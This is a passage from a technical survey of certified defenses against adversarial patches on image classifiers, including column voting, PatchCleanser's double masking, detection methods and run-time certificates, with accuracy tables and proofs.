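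On ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of the photographs against a patch covering 2% of the pixels, while Clipped BagNet certified 7.1%. Salman and colleagues measured about 3 seconds for a batch of 1,024 photographs with either defense, versus 150 seconds for a column vote with ResNet-50. But PatchGuard's masks are made for one patch size, so its certificates don't hold for larger patches.

### Counting the votes at each position

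PatchGuard, Clipped BagNet and BagCert also share a tighter way of certifying the vote than requiring a lead of 2Δ. That rule assumes every view the patch touches had voted for the winner. Often some had already voted for another label, and the attacker gains less by controlling those.

The tighter method checks each patch position separately. It discards the votes of all views the patch touches and counts the rest. The winner is safe at that position if its remaining votes exceed each rival's remaining votes plus the number of touched views.

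For example, suppose five views of a photograph vote panda, cat, panda, panda, panda, and a patch can touch two neighbouring views. Panda leads by three votes, but the simple rule requires a lead of four. If the patch touches the last two views, panda keeps two votes and cat could rise from one to three, so the check fails. If it touches the first two, panda keeps three votes and cat can reach only two, so the check succeeds. The image gets a certificate only if every position passes.

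*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this count to columns of width 19 with a modern base classifier. The method certified 41.0% of ImageNet against the 32 by 32 patch, with 70.3% clean accuracy. Adding PatchGuard's masks raised certified accuracy to 43.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 68.9%, because the masks also remove votes from unattacked images. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) extended the same kind of reasoning to several classifiers at once by checking which combinations of labels a single patch could produce.

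### Vision transformers and hidden tokens

The largest gains came from changing the base classifier from a convolutional network to a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the tile's content and position. In every layer, each token can use information from all the others. A convolutional network combines distant parts of the image only gradually, over many layers, and on a column view most of that computation is on blank pixels.

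Salman and colleagues realised that a transformer can skip the blank pixels. Because each token carries its position, the defender can delete the tokens of completely hidden tiles and run the network on the rest. A photograph is split into 14 by 14, or 196, tiles. A column 19 pixels wide usually crosses two columns of tiles, which leaves 28 tokens. Deleting the other 168 hardly changed the network's predictions.

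Salman and colleagues kept the column vote and its certificate unchanged and compared networks of similar size. With columns of width 19 and a 32 by 32 patch, ResNet-50 reached 51.5% clean and 18.3% certified accuracy, while a small transformer reached 63.5% and 31.6% and was more than ten times as fast. Some of the improvement over Levine and Feizi's original figures came from changes in training rather than from transformers. ResNets overfit badly on column views, and stopping training earlier improved them considerably.

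The defender can save more time by using only every t-th column. The formula for receptive fields still applies, with the column width in place of r. At t = 10, it gives five touched views for both the 32-pixel patch and a 23-pixel patch (1% of the photograph), so certified accuracy was 36.9% for both sizes. The larger transformer needed 3.2 seconds for 1,024 photographs at this setting, about five times as long as an ordinary ResNet-50.

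Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, trained the transformer to fill in what it cannot see. Their method, ECViT, works in three stages:

1. Show about 60% of the image and train the network to reconstruct the whole of it.
2. Show 30% and train it to reconstruct the surrounding 60%.
3. Show one narrow column and train it to reconstruct the surrounding 30%.

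The network learns to classify at the same time. It reconstructs tokens from another trained model, since predicting exact pixels from a thin strip would be very hard. ECViT also lets tokens exchange information only within the same column, so one run can process several columns in parallel.

ECViT certified 41.7% of ImageNet against the 32 by 32 patch. Salman and colleagues had already certified 38.2% with a plain transformer of the same size and column width, so the gain over the best earlier version is about 3.5 points. The comparison within the ECViT paper overstates the gain, at about ten points, because the plain transformer there scored lower than Salman's.

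ViP started from a transformer that had already learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, then followed Salman and colleagues' training settings, which makes the comparison fairer. With columns of width 19, certified accuracy rose from 38.3% to 40.3%. A larger network helped more, reaching 45.4% certified accuracy when using every fifth column, compared with 39.6% for the base model.

The table compares these defenses on ImageNet against a 32 by 32 patch. Salman and colleagues measured all the times except ECViT's. Chen and colleagues measured that one on older hardware, and it includes the time spent preparing the images.

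| Defense | Column width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for 1,024 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | – | 49.5% | 7.1% | 3.1 s |
| BagCert | – | 46.0% | 23.0% | not reported |
| PatchGuard | – | 54.6% | 26.0% | 3.1 s |
| Column vote, ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 150 s |
| Smoothed ViT, base | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 32 s |
| Smoothed ViT, base, every tenth column | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |
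| Smoothed ViT, base | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 59 s |
| ECViT, base | 37 | 78.6% | 41.7% | 41 s |
| ViP, base | 37 | 75.8% | 40.4% | not reported |
| ViP, large, every fifth column | 19 | 74.1% | 45.4% | not reported |

*Filtered-ViT* (2025) still criticises derandomized smoothing for its lower clean accuracy and slow inference. The accuracy criticism is now much weaker on ImageNet, because ECViT comes within about three points of the 81.8% that an undefended transformer of the same size reaches. Inference speed depends on the settings, as the table shows. The gap between clean and certified accuracy remains large. Even the best of these models leaves more than a third of its correct answers without a certificate.

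### What a small view hides from the classifier

A narrow view keeps the patch out of most votes, but it also hides most of the object from the base classifier. In an extreme case reported by Levine and Feizi, the base classifier saw a single pixel of an MNIST digit and had to vote every time, and clean and certified accuracy were both 10.8%. The defended model apparently predicted the same digit for every image, so no patch could change its prediction, but it was useless as a classifier.

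Their results for a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10 show the conflict at more useful widths:

| Column width | Columns touched, of 32 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

At width 11, the winning class needs a lead of 30 votes out of 32 columns. Surprisingly, almost half of the images still meet this condition. The best width hardly depended on the patch size, so a defender can train one model and compute certificates for many sizes.

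The trade-off is less severe on ImageNet. When Salman and colleagues widened the columns from 19 to 37 pixels, a 32 by 32 patch could touch 68 of them instead of 50. Clean accuracy rose by four points and certified accuracy stayed the same. The wider columns must have increased the winning margins just enough to offset the attacker's 18 extra votes.

Road signs are much harder, and for stop-sign attacks this matters more than the progress on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues tested the column vote on German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the image, and it reached only 73.0% clean and 30.1% certified accuracy. As with randomized ablation, this is probably because many signs differ only in a small detail that most views miss. Saxena and colleagues, who mask out possible patches and leave the rest of the sign visible, reported 93.7% and 60.0% for a patch of the same relative size.

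Improving the classifier can't remove the limit on patch size, because an attacker whose patch touches at least half the columns can tie or overturn even a unanimous vote. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, columns of width 19 can certify answers against patches at most 93 pixels wide, and columns of width 37 against patches at most 75 pixels wide. Columns one pixel wide would raise the limit to 111 pixels, but each would give the classifier almost no information.

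Zhou and colleagues noticed that earlier certificates for defenses that return several labels compare the correct label with one rival at a time, and let the attacker use the same votes again in each comparison. Suppose 17 views give nine votes to panda, four to dog and four to cat, and the patch touches three panda views, leaving panda with six votes. Either dog or cat could reach seven with those three votes, so under the older method panda might fall to third place. But the attacker has only three votes in total and would need four to lift both rivals to six, so panda stays in the top two.

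Their method, CostCert, adds up the votes needed at each patch position to push the correct label out of the top k, and compares the smallest such total with the number of votes the attacker controls. On ImageNet with a 32 by 32 patch, it certified that the correct label stays among the top five for 66.4% of the photographs, compared with 52.1% for the older count. With a 96 by 96 patch, which can touch 114 of the 224 columns, the older count certified nothing for lists of five or ten labels, while CostCert still certified between 29.9% and 57.3%, depending on the image collection and the length of the list. When only the top label matters, as in recognizing a stop sign, CostCert certifies exactly the same images as the older count.

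## Masking the patch out twice

PatchCleanser hides only a square somewhat larger than the patch, whereas the column vote hides almost the whole photograph. If the defender knew where the patch was, one mask would be enough. The classifier would then only have to recognise a partly covered object, which modern networks do well.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser makes many copies of the image, each with a mask in a different place. Most of the copies still show the patch, and the attacker may control the label of every copy that does, so a majority vote could fail. PatchCleanser instead uses a second round of masks to work out which label came from a copy without the patch.

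### A set of masks that covers every patch

Trying a mask at every possible position would require running the network tens of thousands of times. Xiang and colleagues use a much smaller covering mask set, in which at least one mask completely covers any allowed patch. The masks have to be larger than the patch so that they can be spaced further apart.

Take a row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. Three masks, each three pixels wide, are enough:

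```
pixel      1 2 3 4 5 6
mask A     m m m . . .
mask B     . . m m m .
mask C     . . . m m m
```

Mask A covers a patch that starts at pixel 1 or 2, mask B covers one that starts at 3 or 4, and mask C covers one that starts at 5.

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the width m of each mask are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

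m = p + s − 1.

The patch has n − p + 1 possible starting positions. A mask of width m completely covers any patch that starts at one of s = m − p + 1 neighbouring positions, so k masks placed s pixels apart cover every possible patch position. If the last mask would run past the edge, the defender moves it back until it fits. A two-dimensional image needs the same spacing in both directions, which gives k² masks. The method also works for other shapes and for several patches, but it then needs more masks.

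For the 32 by 32 sticker on a 224 by 224 photograph, Xiang and colleagues use six masks in each direction. The sticker has 193 possible starting positions across, so the stride is s = ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33 and the mask width is m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. This gives 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, each with four times the area of the sticker and hiding about 8% of the photograph. The certificate described below requires correct answers under every pair of masks, so to withstand a sticker that covers 2% of the photograph, the classifier must be correct with up to 16% of it missing.

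If there were fewer masks, each would have to be larger. With three in each direction, every mask would be 96 pixels wide and hide 18% of the photograph.

### Two rounds and three exits

Given an image that may or may not contain a patch, PatchCleanser works as follows:

1. Classify one copy of the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label (exit 1).
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the set as a second mask, and classify all the results. If they all have the same label as the first mask alone, return it (exit 2).
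3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round (exit 3).

Suppose the photograph shows a dog, the attacker wants the label "cat", and the set has only four masks, A to D. The attacker's patch lies under mask B and no other. Here are three versions of the photograph:

| Version | A | B | C | D | Second round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | dog | dog | dog | dog | not needed | dog, exit 1 |
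| Strong patch | cat | dog | cat | cat | B with A, B, C or D: always dog | dog, exit 2 |
| Weaker patch | dog | dog | dog | cat | D with A, C or D: cat; D with B: dog | dog, exit 3 |

With the strong patch, three of the four masks give "cat" in the first round. Mask B gives "dog" because it covers the patch, and the label stays "dog" whichever second mask is added. With the weaker patch, only mask D gives "cat". In the second round, adding mask B covers the patch and changes the label back to "dog", so PatchCleanser discards "cat" and returns the majority label, "dog".

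With the 36 masks for the 32 by 32 sticker, most sticker positions lie wholly under exactly one mask, and none lies wholly under more than four. The attacker may therefore control 35 of the 36 first-round labels, a much larger majority than three to one, and PatchCleanser can still return the correct label.

### Why no exit returns a wrong label

The guarantee depends on a condition called two-mask correctness. For an unaltered image x with correct label y, the base classifier F has to satisfy

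F(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for all masks m₁ and m₂ in the set,

where each mask is a grid of zeros in the hidden square and ones elsewhere. The two masks may be the same, so the condition also requires a correct label under every single mask. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the mask set covers every allowed patch and this condition holds, PatchCleanser returns y for every patched version of x.

Let x′ be any patched version, and let m* be a mask that covers the whole patch. The patched and the original image differ only under m*, so they become identical once m* is in place. By two-mask correctness, the classifier therefore gives the label y whenever m* is one of the masks, whether alone or with a second mask. This rules out a mistake at each exit:

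- **Exit 1** returns a wrong label only if every mask in the first round gives that wrong label. But m* gives y.
- **Exit 2** returns a wrong label only if some first mask gives the same wrong label with every second mask. But one of those second masks is m*, and with m* in place the label is y.
- **Exit 3** returns a wrong label only if the most common label is wrong. Mask m* then disagrees with the majority, so PatchCleanser tests it in the second round. Every second mask again gives y, and PatchCleanser would already have returned y at exit 2.

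The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works or what the patch looks like, so it holds for any network and any attacker who stays within the patch set. The defender can check the condition without constructing any patches, because it concerns only the unaltered image.

There are 36 × 36 = 1,296 ways to choose a first and a second mask, but their order doesn't change the resulting picture. That leaves 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, or 666 distinct pictures to check. One wrong label loses the certificate. If errors were independent, a classifier that was right on 99.9% of masked pictures would label all 666 correctly only about half the time. The method works because, in practice, errors cluster on the same difficult photographs.

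### Results on ImageNet

Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with the defenses available at the time. The table gives clean accuracy for the 2% patch and certified accuracy for square patches of three sizes.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Column vote, original version | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
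| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 58.4% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

The same vision transformer without any defense labels 84.8% of the photographs correctly, so PatchCleanser lowers its clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy for the 2% patch is higher than the clean accuracy of any earlier defense in the table.

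Part of this lead comes from better networks. The column vote also improved greatly once researchers switched it to vision transformers, and its best version certified 45.4%, about 17 points below PatchCleanser. The remaining gap is probably because PatchCleanser leaves more of the photograph visible. Its two masks leave at least 84% visible, while a column 19 pixels wide shows about 8%.

The second mask accounts for more than half of the loss in certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues certified 74.3% of the photographs when they used the same masks in a single-round defense, which guarantees only that an attack will raise an alarm. The first mask therefore lowers accuracy by about ten points, and the second lowers it by about twelve more.

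Certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a 64 by 64 patch and to 20.5% for a 112 by 112 patch, which covers a quarter of the photograph. For the larger patch, each of the 36 masks must be 130 pixels wide, and two of them can hide about 65% of the photograph, so it is surprising that a fifth of the photographs still pass. The column vote with columns of width 19 certifies none of them at that patch size.

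A defender who overestimates the patch size keeps the guarantee but certifies fewer photographs. Masks built for a 64 by 64 patch also cover every 32 by 32 patch, but they certify 46.1% of photographs instead of 62.1%. Clean accuracy barely changes, staying above 80% even with masks for 112 by 112 patches.

On CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues enlarged the images to 224 by 224 pixels and certified 89.1% of them against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. The best earlier defense in their comparison certified 60.0%.

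### The cost of many runs

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per photograph. Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard, which run their networks once, took 12 and 44 milliseconds, while the original column vote took 4,740. Using fewer, larger masks cut PatchCleanser's time to as little as 79 milliseconds but lowered its certified accuracy to 44.3%.

PatchCleanser's running time depends on the image. If all the labels agree in the first round, 36 runs of the classifier are enough, but each mask that yields a different label from the majority can add dozens more. In a later measurement on a different GPU, PatchCleanser processed 2.1 photographs per second, compared with 191.7 for an undefended transformer. It was about 91 times slower, so an average unaltered photograph seems to need far more than 36 runs. An attacker could presumably slow it further with a patch that produces many differing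 labels, forcing it to classify up to 666 distinct masked pictures. Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant with the same guarantee whose worst-case number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but it is less accurate on unaltered photographs.

The defender runs certification separately, once per test set. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MRCert* that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs takes 38 to 40 hours.

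### Masking features instead of pixels

PatchCleanser runs the whole network on every masked copy of the image. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids much of this computation by running the early layers only once. Those layers have small receptive fields, as in PatchGuard, so a patch can corrupt only part of the feature grid. *PATCHCURE* then applies both rounds of masks to the features and reruns only the later layers, which have large receptive fields. The same proof applies, with the corrupted part of the grid in place of the patch.

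The defender can choose where to split the network. If the split comes after the last of the transformer's 12 main layers, each masked copy requires only an average and a simple final classification. With an earlier split, more layers must be repeated for each copy, but more layers can combine information from distant parts of the photograph.

The table shows some results for a 32 by 32 patch. "Strips" are full-height parts of the image within which the early layers can exchange information.

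| Defense | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Photographs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, split after layer 12, 32-pixel strips | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 12, 16-pixel strips | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| PatchCURE, split after layer 6, 32-pixel strips | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
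| PatchCURE, most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs almost as fast as an undefended transformer, and its certified accuracy is 18 points higher than PatchGuard's. PatchCleanser's figures are slightly lower here than in its original evaluation because the networks were trained on less data.

The fast versions certify less than PatchCleanser because of the width of their strips. A photograph has seven strips of 32 pixels, and a 32-pixel sticker can touch two of them, so each mask must hide at least two strips, and a pair of masks can hide four of the seven. With 16-pixel strips, the sticker can touch three of 14, so a pair of masks hides six. That is a smaller share of the photograph, which fits the higher certified accuracy of the narrower strips.

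PatchCURE's advantage is greatest at high speed. At around ten photographs per second, plain PatchCleanser with fewer masks still does better. It certifies 55.1% at 12.5 photographs per second, while a comparable PatchCURE setting certifies 53.8% at 8.3 per second.

### Training on the hardest masks

A single error among the 666 pictures prevents certification, so the base classifier needs training on masked images. Xiang and colleagues trained PatchCleanser's networks with Cutout, which blanks out squares at random places in the training images. They used two 128-by-128-pixel squares per photograph.

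Random squares often miss the parts of the object that matter. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead trains on masks that cause high error in the current network. Testing all 666 mask combinations for each training image would take too long, so the paper's method, Greedy Cutout, searches in two steps. It finds the single mask that raises the error most, keeps it in place, and then finds the second mask that raises the error most. This takes 71 runs of the network. A faster version first tries nine large masks and then only the smaller masks that cover the worst large one, which reduces the total to 26.

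The certificate itself stays the same, since only the training changes. With 36 masks, Greedy Cutout had these effects on certified accuracy:

| Network and test | Cutout | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, ImageNet, 2% patch | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet, 3% patch | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| ResNet, ImageNet, 2% patch | 54.3% | 58.9% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10, 2.4% patch | 87.9% | 92.0% |

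The transformer's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by about one point. The gains were larger for bigger patches and for the ResNet, which had been less robust to masking.

Saha and colleagues also trained on random pairs of masks from the certificate's own set. This did no better than ordinary Cutout, which suggests that the difficulty of the masks matters more than their exact size and position. Greedy Cutout's quick search for the worst pair worked nearly as well as an exhaustive search. For a ResNet with nine masks and a 3% patch, certified accuracy was 45.1% with random pairs, 51.2% with Greedy Cutout, and 51.6% with the exhaustive search.

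Training on masked images helps far more when a network has never seen them before. On German road signs, for example, Saxena and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 4.8% to 60.0% by training on random mask pairs. But training can't help when two masks cover the whole object in a photograph, and Saha and colleagues show several such cases.

### Estimating an unknown patch size

PatchCleanser needs an upper limit on the patch size before it can choose its masks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, tried to estimate the size from the attacked image. They start with masks that cover about a quarter of the image and run both rounds of masking. As long as some first mask gives the same label with every second mask, they assume the masks are at least as large as the patch and try smaller ones. When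 no first mask does this, they run PatchCleanser with the last size that worked.

The method always overestimated the patch size, which is the safe direction to err, but this reduced certified accuracy. On ImageNet, it estimated a 30-pixel patch at 51 pixels on average, and certified accuracy fell from 57.9% to 53.3%. It estimated a 50-pixel patch at 85 pixels, and certified accuracy fell from 53.2% to 31.9%.

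The guarantee also assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image and that any visible pixel of it is enough to fool the classifier. Yang and colleagues describe the second assumption as a defense against the strongest possible patch, but here a weaker patch may be more dangerous. If a patch loses its effect when only part of it is masked, masks smaller than the patch can pass the test, and the estimate is too low. PatchCleanser would then run with masks that cannot cover the whole patch, and its proof would no longer apply. An attacker who knows the defense can choose such a patch, so a fixed, generous limit on patch size is safer.

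### CertMask's claim to need only one round

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, 13.4 points more than PatchCleanser, with a single round of masking. CertMask arranges its masks so that a chosen number of them, six in the main tests, fully cover any patch. If all the masked copies of the image get the same label, it returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, it returns that one, assuming it came from the six copies without the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

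The paper's theorems establish when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed to cover every position. They do not prove that the returned label is correct, which the three-exit proof does for PatchCleanser.

The dog photograph shows why this step is missing. Each patch there lies under one mask, so CertMask's rule would look for a label that appears exactly once. Suppose the attacker finds a patch under mask B that produces the labels cat, dog, cat and fox. "Dog" and "fox" both appear once. A photograph of a fox with a patch under mask D could produce the same four labels, even if the classifier labeled both unaltered photographs correctly with any one mask applied. Any rule that uses only these four labels must therefore be wrong about at least one of the photographs. PatchCleanser can tell them apart because it also uses the labels produced when a second mask covers the remaining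 suspect area.

Requiring six masks per patch doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker could aim for six copies labelled "fox" too. A simpler attack is to leave one extra copy labelled "dog", so that label appears seven times instead of six. If all the other copies are labelled "cat", no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns "cat". Such patches may be hard to find for a real network, but a certificate has to rule them out.

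The 75.5% is therefore not a certified accuracy in PatchCleanser's sense. It may be the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly under each single mask. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for their single-round alarm. For a 3% patch, the figure also fell from 78.6% to 74.0% as the number of masks covering each patch rose from one to six, as we would expect if each additional mask gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

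CertMask's claim of optimal coverage doesn't hold for the usual setting either. For a 32-pixel patch and 64-pixel masks, its formula gives a minimum of 224 / (64 − 32) = 7 masks in each direction, yet PatchCleanser covers every patch with six. The formula counts positions that need no mask because it allows the patch's centre to lie right up to the edge of the image, which is impossible for a patch that fits inside the image.

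A single round doesn't necessarily take less computation, either. In the 2% test, CertMask used masks of 48 by 48 pixels, and by its own formula it needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 of them. That is almost twice as many pictures as PatchCleanser checks for a full certificate, and more than 30 times as many as it classifies when its first round is unanimous. Lyu and colleagues correctly say that the computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, but they report no running times.

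### The best certified figures in 2026

Apart from CertMask, Greedy Cutout appears to have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch, at 63.1%, with a clean accuracy of 82.0%. Lyu and colleagues quote 64.9% for the same method, perhaps from a later version of the paper. Greedy Cutout also has the best figure for a 3% patch, at 62.3%.

The record has therefore barely moved since PatchCleanser reached 62.1%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to multi-label images, still treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label images. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues chose PatchCURE as the leading masking defense for their comparison, and the version they ran certified 53.4%.

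Progress since 2022 has mostly been in speed. A system that runs about as fast as an undefended transformer can now reach 47.1% certified accuracy, up from PatchGuard's 26.0%, though its clean accuracy is only 76.3%.

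## Certificates for images that may already carry a patch

Certified accuracy gives no guarantee for any one image from a road camera, because that image has no label and may already show a sticker. PatchCleanser's 62.1% on ImageNet means that about 62% of new photographs from the same source should withstand any single patch of the stated size, but not which ones. The average is also a poor guide when the attacker can choose the target, because about 38 out of a hundred signs would lack a certificate and the attacker can look for a weak one among them.

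A deployed system could use either of two further kinds of guarantee, an alarm that provably sounds when a patch has done harm or a certificate that the system can compute from the image it receives.

### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

The defenses described so far aim at certified recovery, which means returning the right label despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee. If an unaltered image has a detection certificate, every patched version of it either gets the right label or triggers an alarm.

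*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea. To protect a 28 by 28 pixel digit against a 5 by 5 patch, the defense slides a grey 7 by 7 square over the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each of the 22 × 22 positions. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so it hides the patch completely at a 3 by 3 group of neighbouring positions. Each 3 by 3 group votes for a label if its nine classifications agree, and otherwise abstains. The defense returns a label if it is the only one to receive votes, and raises an alarm if two or more labels do.

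An unaltered image gets a certificate if every group votes for the correct label. Wherever the attacker then puts the patch, one group hides it and still votes correctly, so a vote for any other label triggers the alarm.

As described, this argument has a gap at the edges of the image. A patch in the corner lies wholly under only one of the 484 squares. The attacker might turn all the other answers into the same wrong label. The corner group would then abstain, and the defense would return that label without an alarm. Letting the squares overhang the edge by two pixels would close the gap, as would raising an alarm whenever any two answers differ.

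The full version of Minority Reports replaces the unanimous vote with a threshold on the group's average confidence. A higher threshold makes more groups abstain, which reduces false alarms on unaltered images but also certifies fewer images, because one abstention prevents a certificate. On CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 patch, results ranged from 92.4% clean and 43.8% certified accuracy to 78.8% clean and 77.6% certified accuracy, depending on the settings. McCoyd and colleagues count a false alarm as an error in both kinds of accuracy.

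### The price in false alarms

Minority Reports needs hundreds of classifications even for a tiny image. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) made the idea practical for photographs by using a vision transformer. Huang and Li released an earlier version, PatchVeto, in 2021. A 32 by 32 patch can touch at most three of the transformer's 16-pixel tiles in each direction, so PatchCensor makes the network ignore a 3 by 3 block of tiles at each of 12 × 12 positions in turn. If all 144 predictions match the prediction for the whole photograph, PatchCensor accepts it. Otherwise it raises an alarm. The method works with an existing transformer, without retraining.

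The table shows the results on unaltered ImageNet photographs without retraining. The undefended transformer labels 81.8% of them correctly.

| Largest patch, share of image | False alarms | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19.7% | 72.0% | 8.3% |
| 2.0% | 26.5% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| 8.2% | 39.6% | 56.4% | 4.0% |
| 25.0% | 60.9% | 37.1% | 2.0% |

Huang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 81.8% at every patch size because their definition ignores alarms. In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues call such figures flawed, citing PatchVeto, ViP and a defense for image segmentation as examples. If false alarms count as errors, PatchCensor's clean accuracy with a 2% patch falls to 67.2%. This equals its certified accuracy, because a photograph is certified exactly when PatchCensor accepts it and labels it correctly. Some alarms are still useful, since the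 transformer had mislabelled almost half of the 26.5% of photographs that set one off.

The single-round alarm that certified 74.3% in PatchCleanser's evaluation was a version of Minority Reports, and 74.3% is at the high end of the same trade-off. When Xiang and colleagues compared the two defenses at a clean accuracy of about 84%, both certified about 60%, so a defender gains nothing by accepting the weaker guarantee at that setting.

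False alarms are a bigger problem on road signs. When set up to detect patches covering 2% of the image, PatchCensor raised an alarm on 58.7% of unaltered German signs. Training on partly hidden signs reduced this to 28.8%.

Xiang and colleagues also object that an attacker can force a detector to raise an alarm every time, which they consider a serious weakness for a fully self-driving car with no human to take over. The patch only has to make two answers differ, not produce a particular wrong label. Huang and colleagues have driver assistance in mind, where the system can warn the driver or choose a cautious manoeuvre. That resolves the objection only if alarms are rare, because a driver who gets one at every fourth ordinary sign will probably start ignoring them.

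### When no alarm sounds

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that an answer is right, because the guarantee covers only images whose unaltered version has a certificate. Suppose a photograph of a dog has four possible masks, and the network answers as follows:

| Version | No mask | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | dog | dog | cat | dog | dog | alarm |
| Patch under mask B | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | "cat", no alarm |

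Mask B hides the part of the dog that the network relies on. The attacker puts the patch there and changes all the other answers to "cat". The patch doesn't affect the answer under mask B, but that answer was already wrong. Huang and colleagues found such cases on ImageNet and concluded that detection offers only a statistical guarantee, not one for an individual image.

In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, attacks by Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) evaded the existing detectors on the vast majority of images that lacked a certificate. Their detector, HiCert, also raises an alarm when the network has low confidence in its answer for any masked copy. It can therefore certify the dog photograph if the network gave "cat" under mask B with low confidence. If an attacker changes all the other answers to "cat", the copy under mask B stays the same,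 and its low confidence sets off the alarm.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, HiCert narrowed the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for ViP. But the extra rule may add false alarms and never removes any. Zhou and colleagues accept the added false alarms because they put safety ahead of convenience.

### Putting the original pixels back

Recovery defenses allow a stronger conclusion about an individual image. Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, start from a simple symmetry. If an attacker turns x into x′ by changing the pixels inside one patch, then putting the original pixels back turns x′ into x. This is also a change inside one patch, so

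if x′ is in A(x), then x is in A(x′).

The defender has only x′ and doesn't know whether it contains a patch. Suppose the defender can prove that the defended classifier D gives the same label to every image in A(x′). The unknown original x is one of those images, so D(x′) = D(x), which means the attacker has not changed D's answer. This proof is a run-time certificate, and it requires neither the original image nor a true label. For few-pixel changes, x is also in A(x′), because x differs from x′ in as many pixels as x′ differs from x.

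A run-time certificate doesn't prove that the answer is correct. If D mislabels the original, it may give x′ the same wrong label with a valid certificate. The proof assumes that the image contains at most one patch, no larger than the stated size. With two separate stickers, the original would usually lie outside A(x′).

The argument doesn't work for detection. Yatsura and colleagues point out that a detector's guarantee depends on the result of its check on both x and x′, and the defender can't run the check on an unknown original.

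For the column vote, the defender can count the votes on the image at hand. With columns 19 pixels wide and a 32 by 32 patch, a certificate requires a lead of more than 100 votes. An existing patch may have reduced the lead by up to 100, so by this simple rule the original image needs a lead of more than 200 to guarantee a run-time certificate after any possible attack.

In general, the defended classifier has to withstand two patches, the real one and a hypothetical one that restores the original image or does further damage. Yatsura and colleagues use this two-patch requirement to estimate, from unaltered test images, how often a deployed system could certify its answers. They tested the estimate only for a patch covering 0.1% of the image.

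### Why double masking gives no certificate after an attack

PatchCleanser can recover the right label from a patched image, but its usual check can't confirm this at run time. Without a true label, the natural substitute is the undefended answer F(x′), which the base classifier gives with no mask. The check then requires

F(x′ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = F(x′) for all masks m₁ and m₂.

Zhou and colleagues prove in their work on MRCert that this always fails if the original passed the same check and the attack changed the undefended answer. Let m* be the mask that covers the patch. With m* in place, x and x′ are identical, so

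F(x′ ⊙ m*) = F(x ⊙ m*) = F(x) ≠ F(x′).

The check includes this case because m₁ and m₂ can both equal m*. The mask that yields the right answer therefore prevents the certificate.

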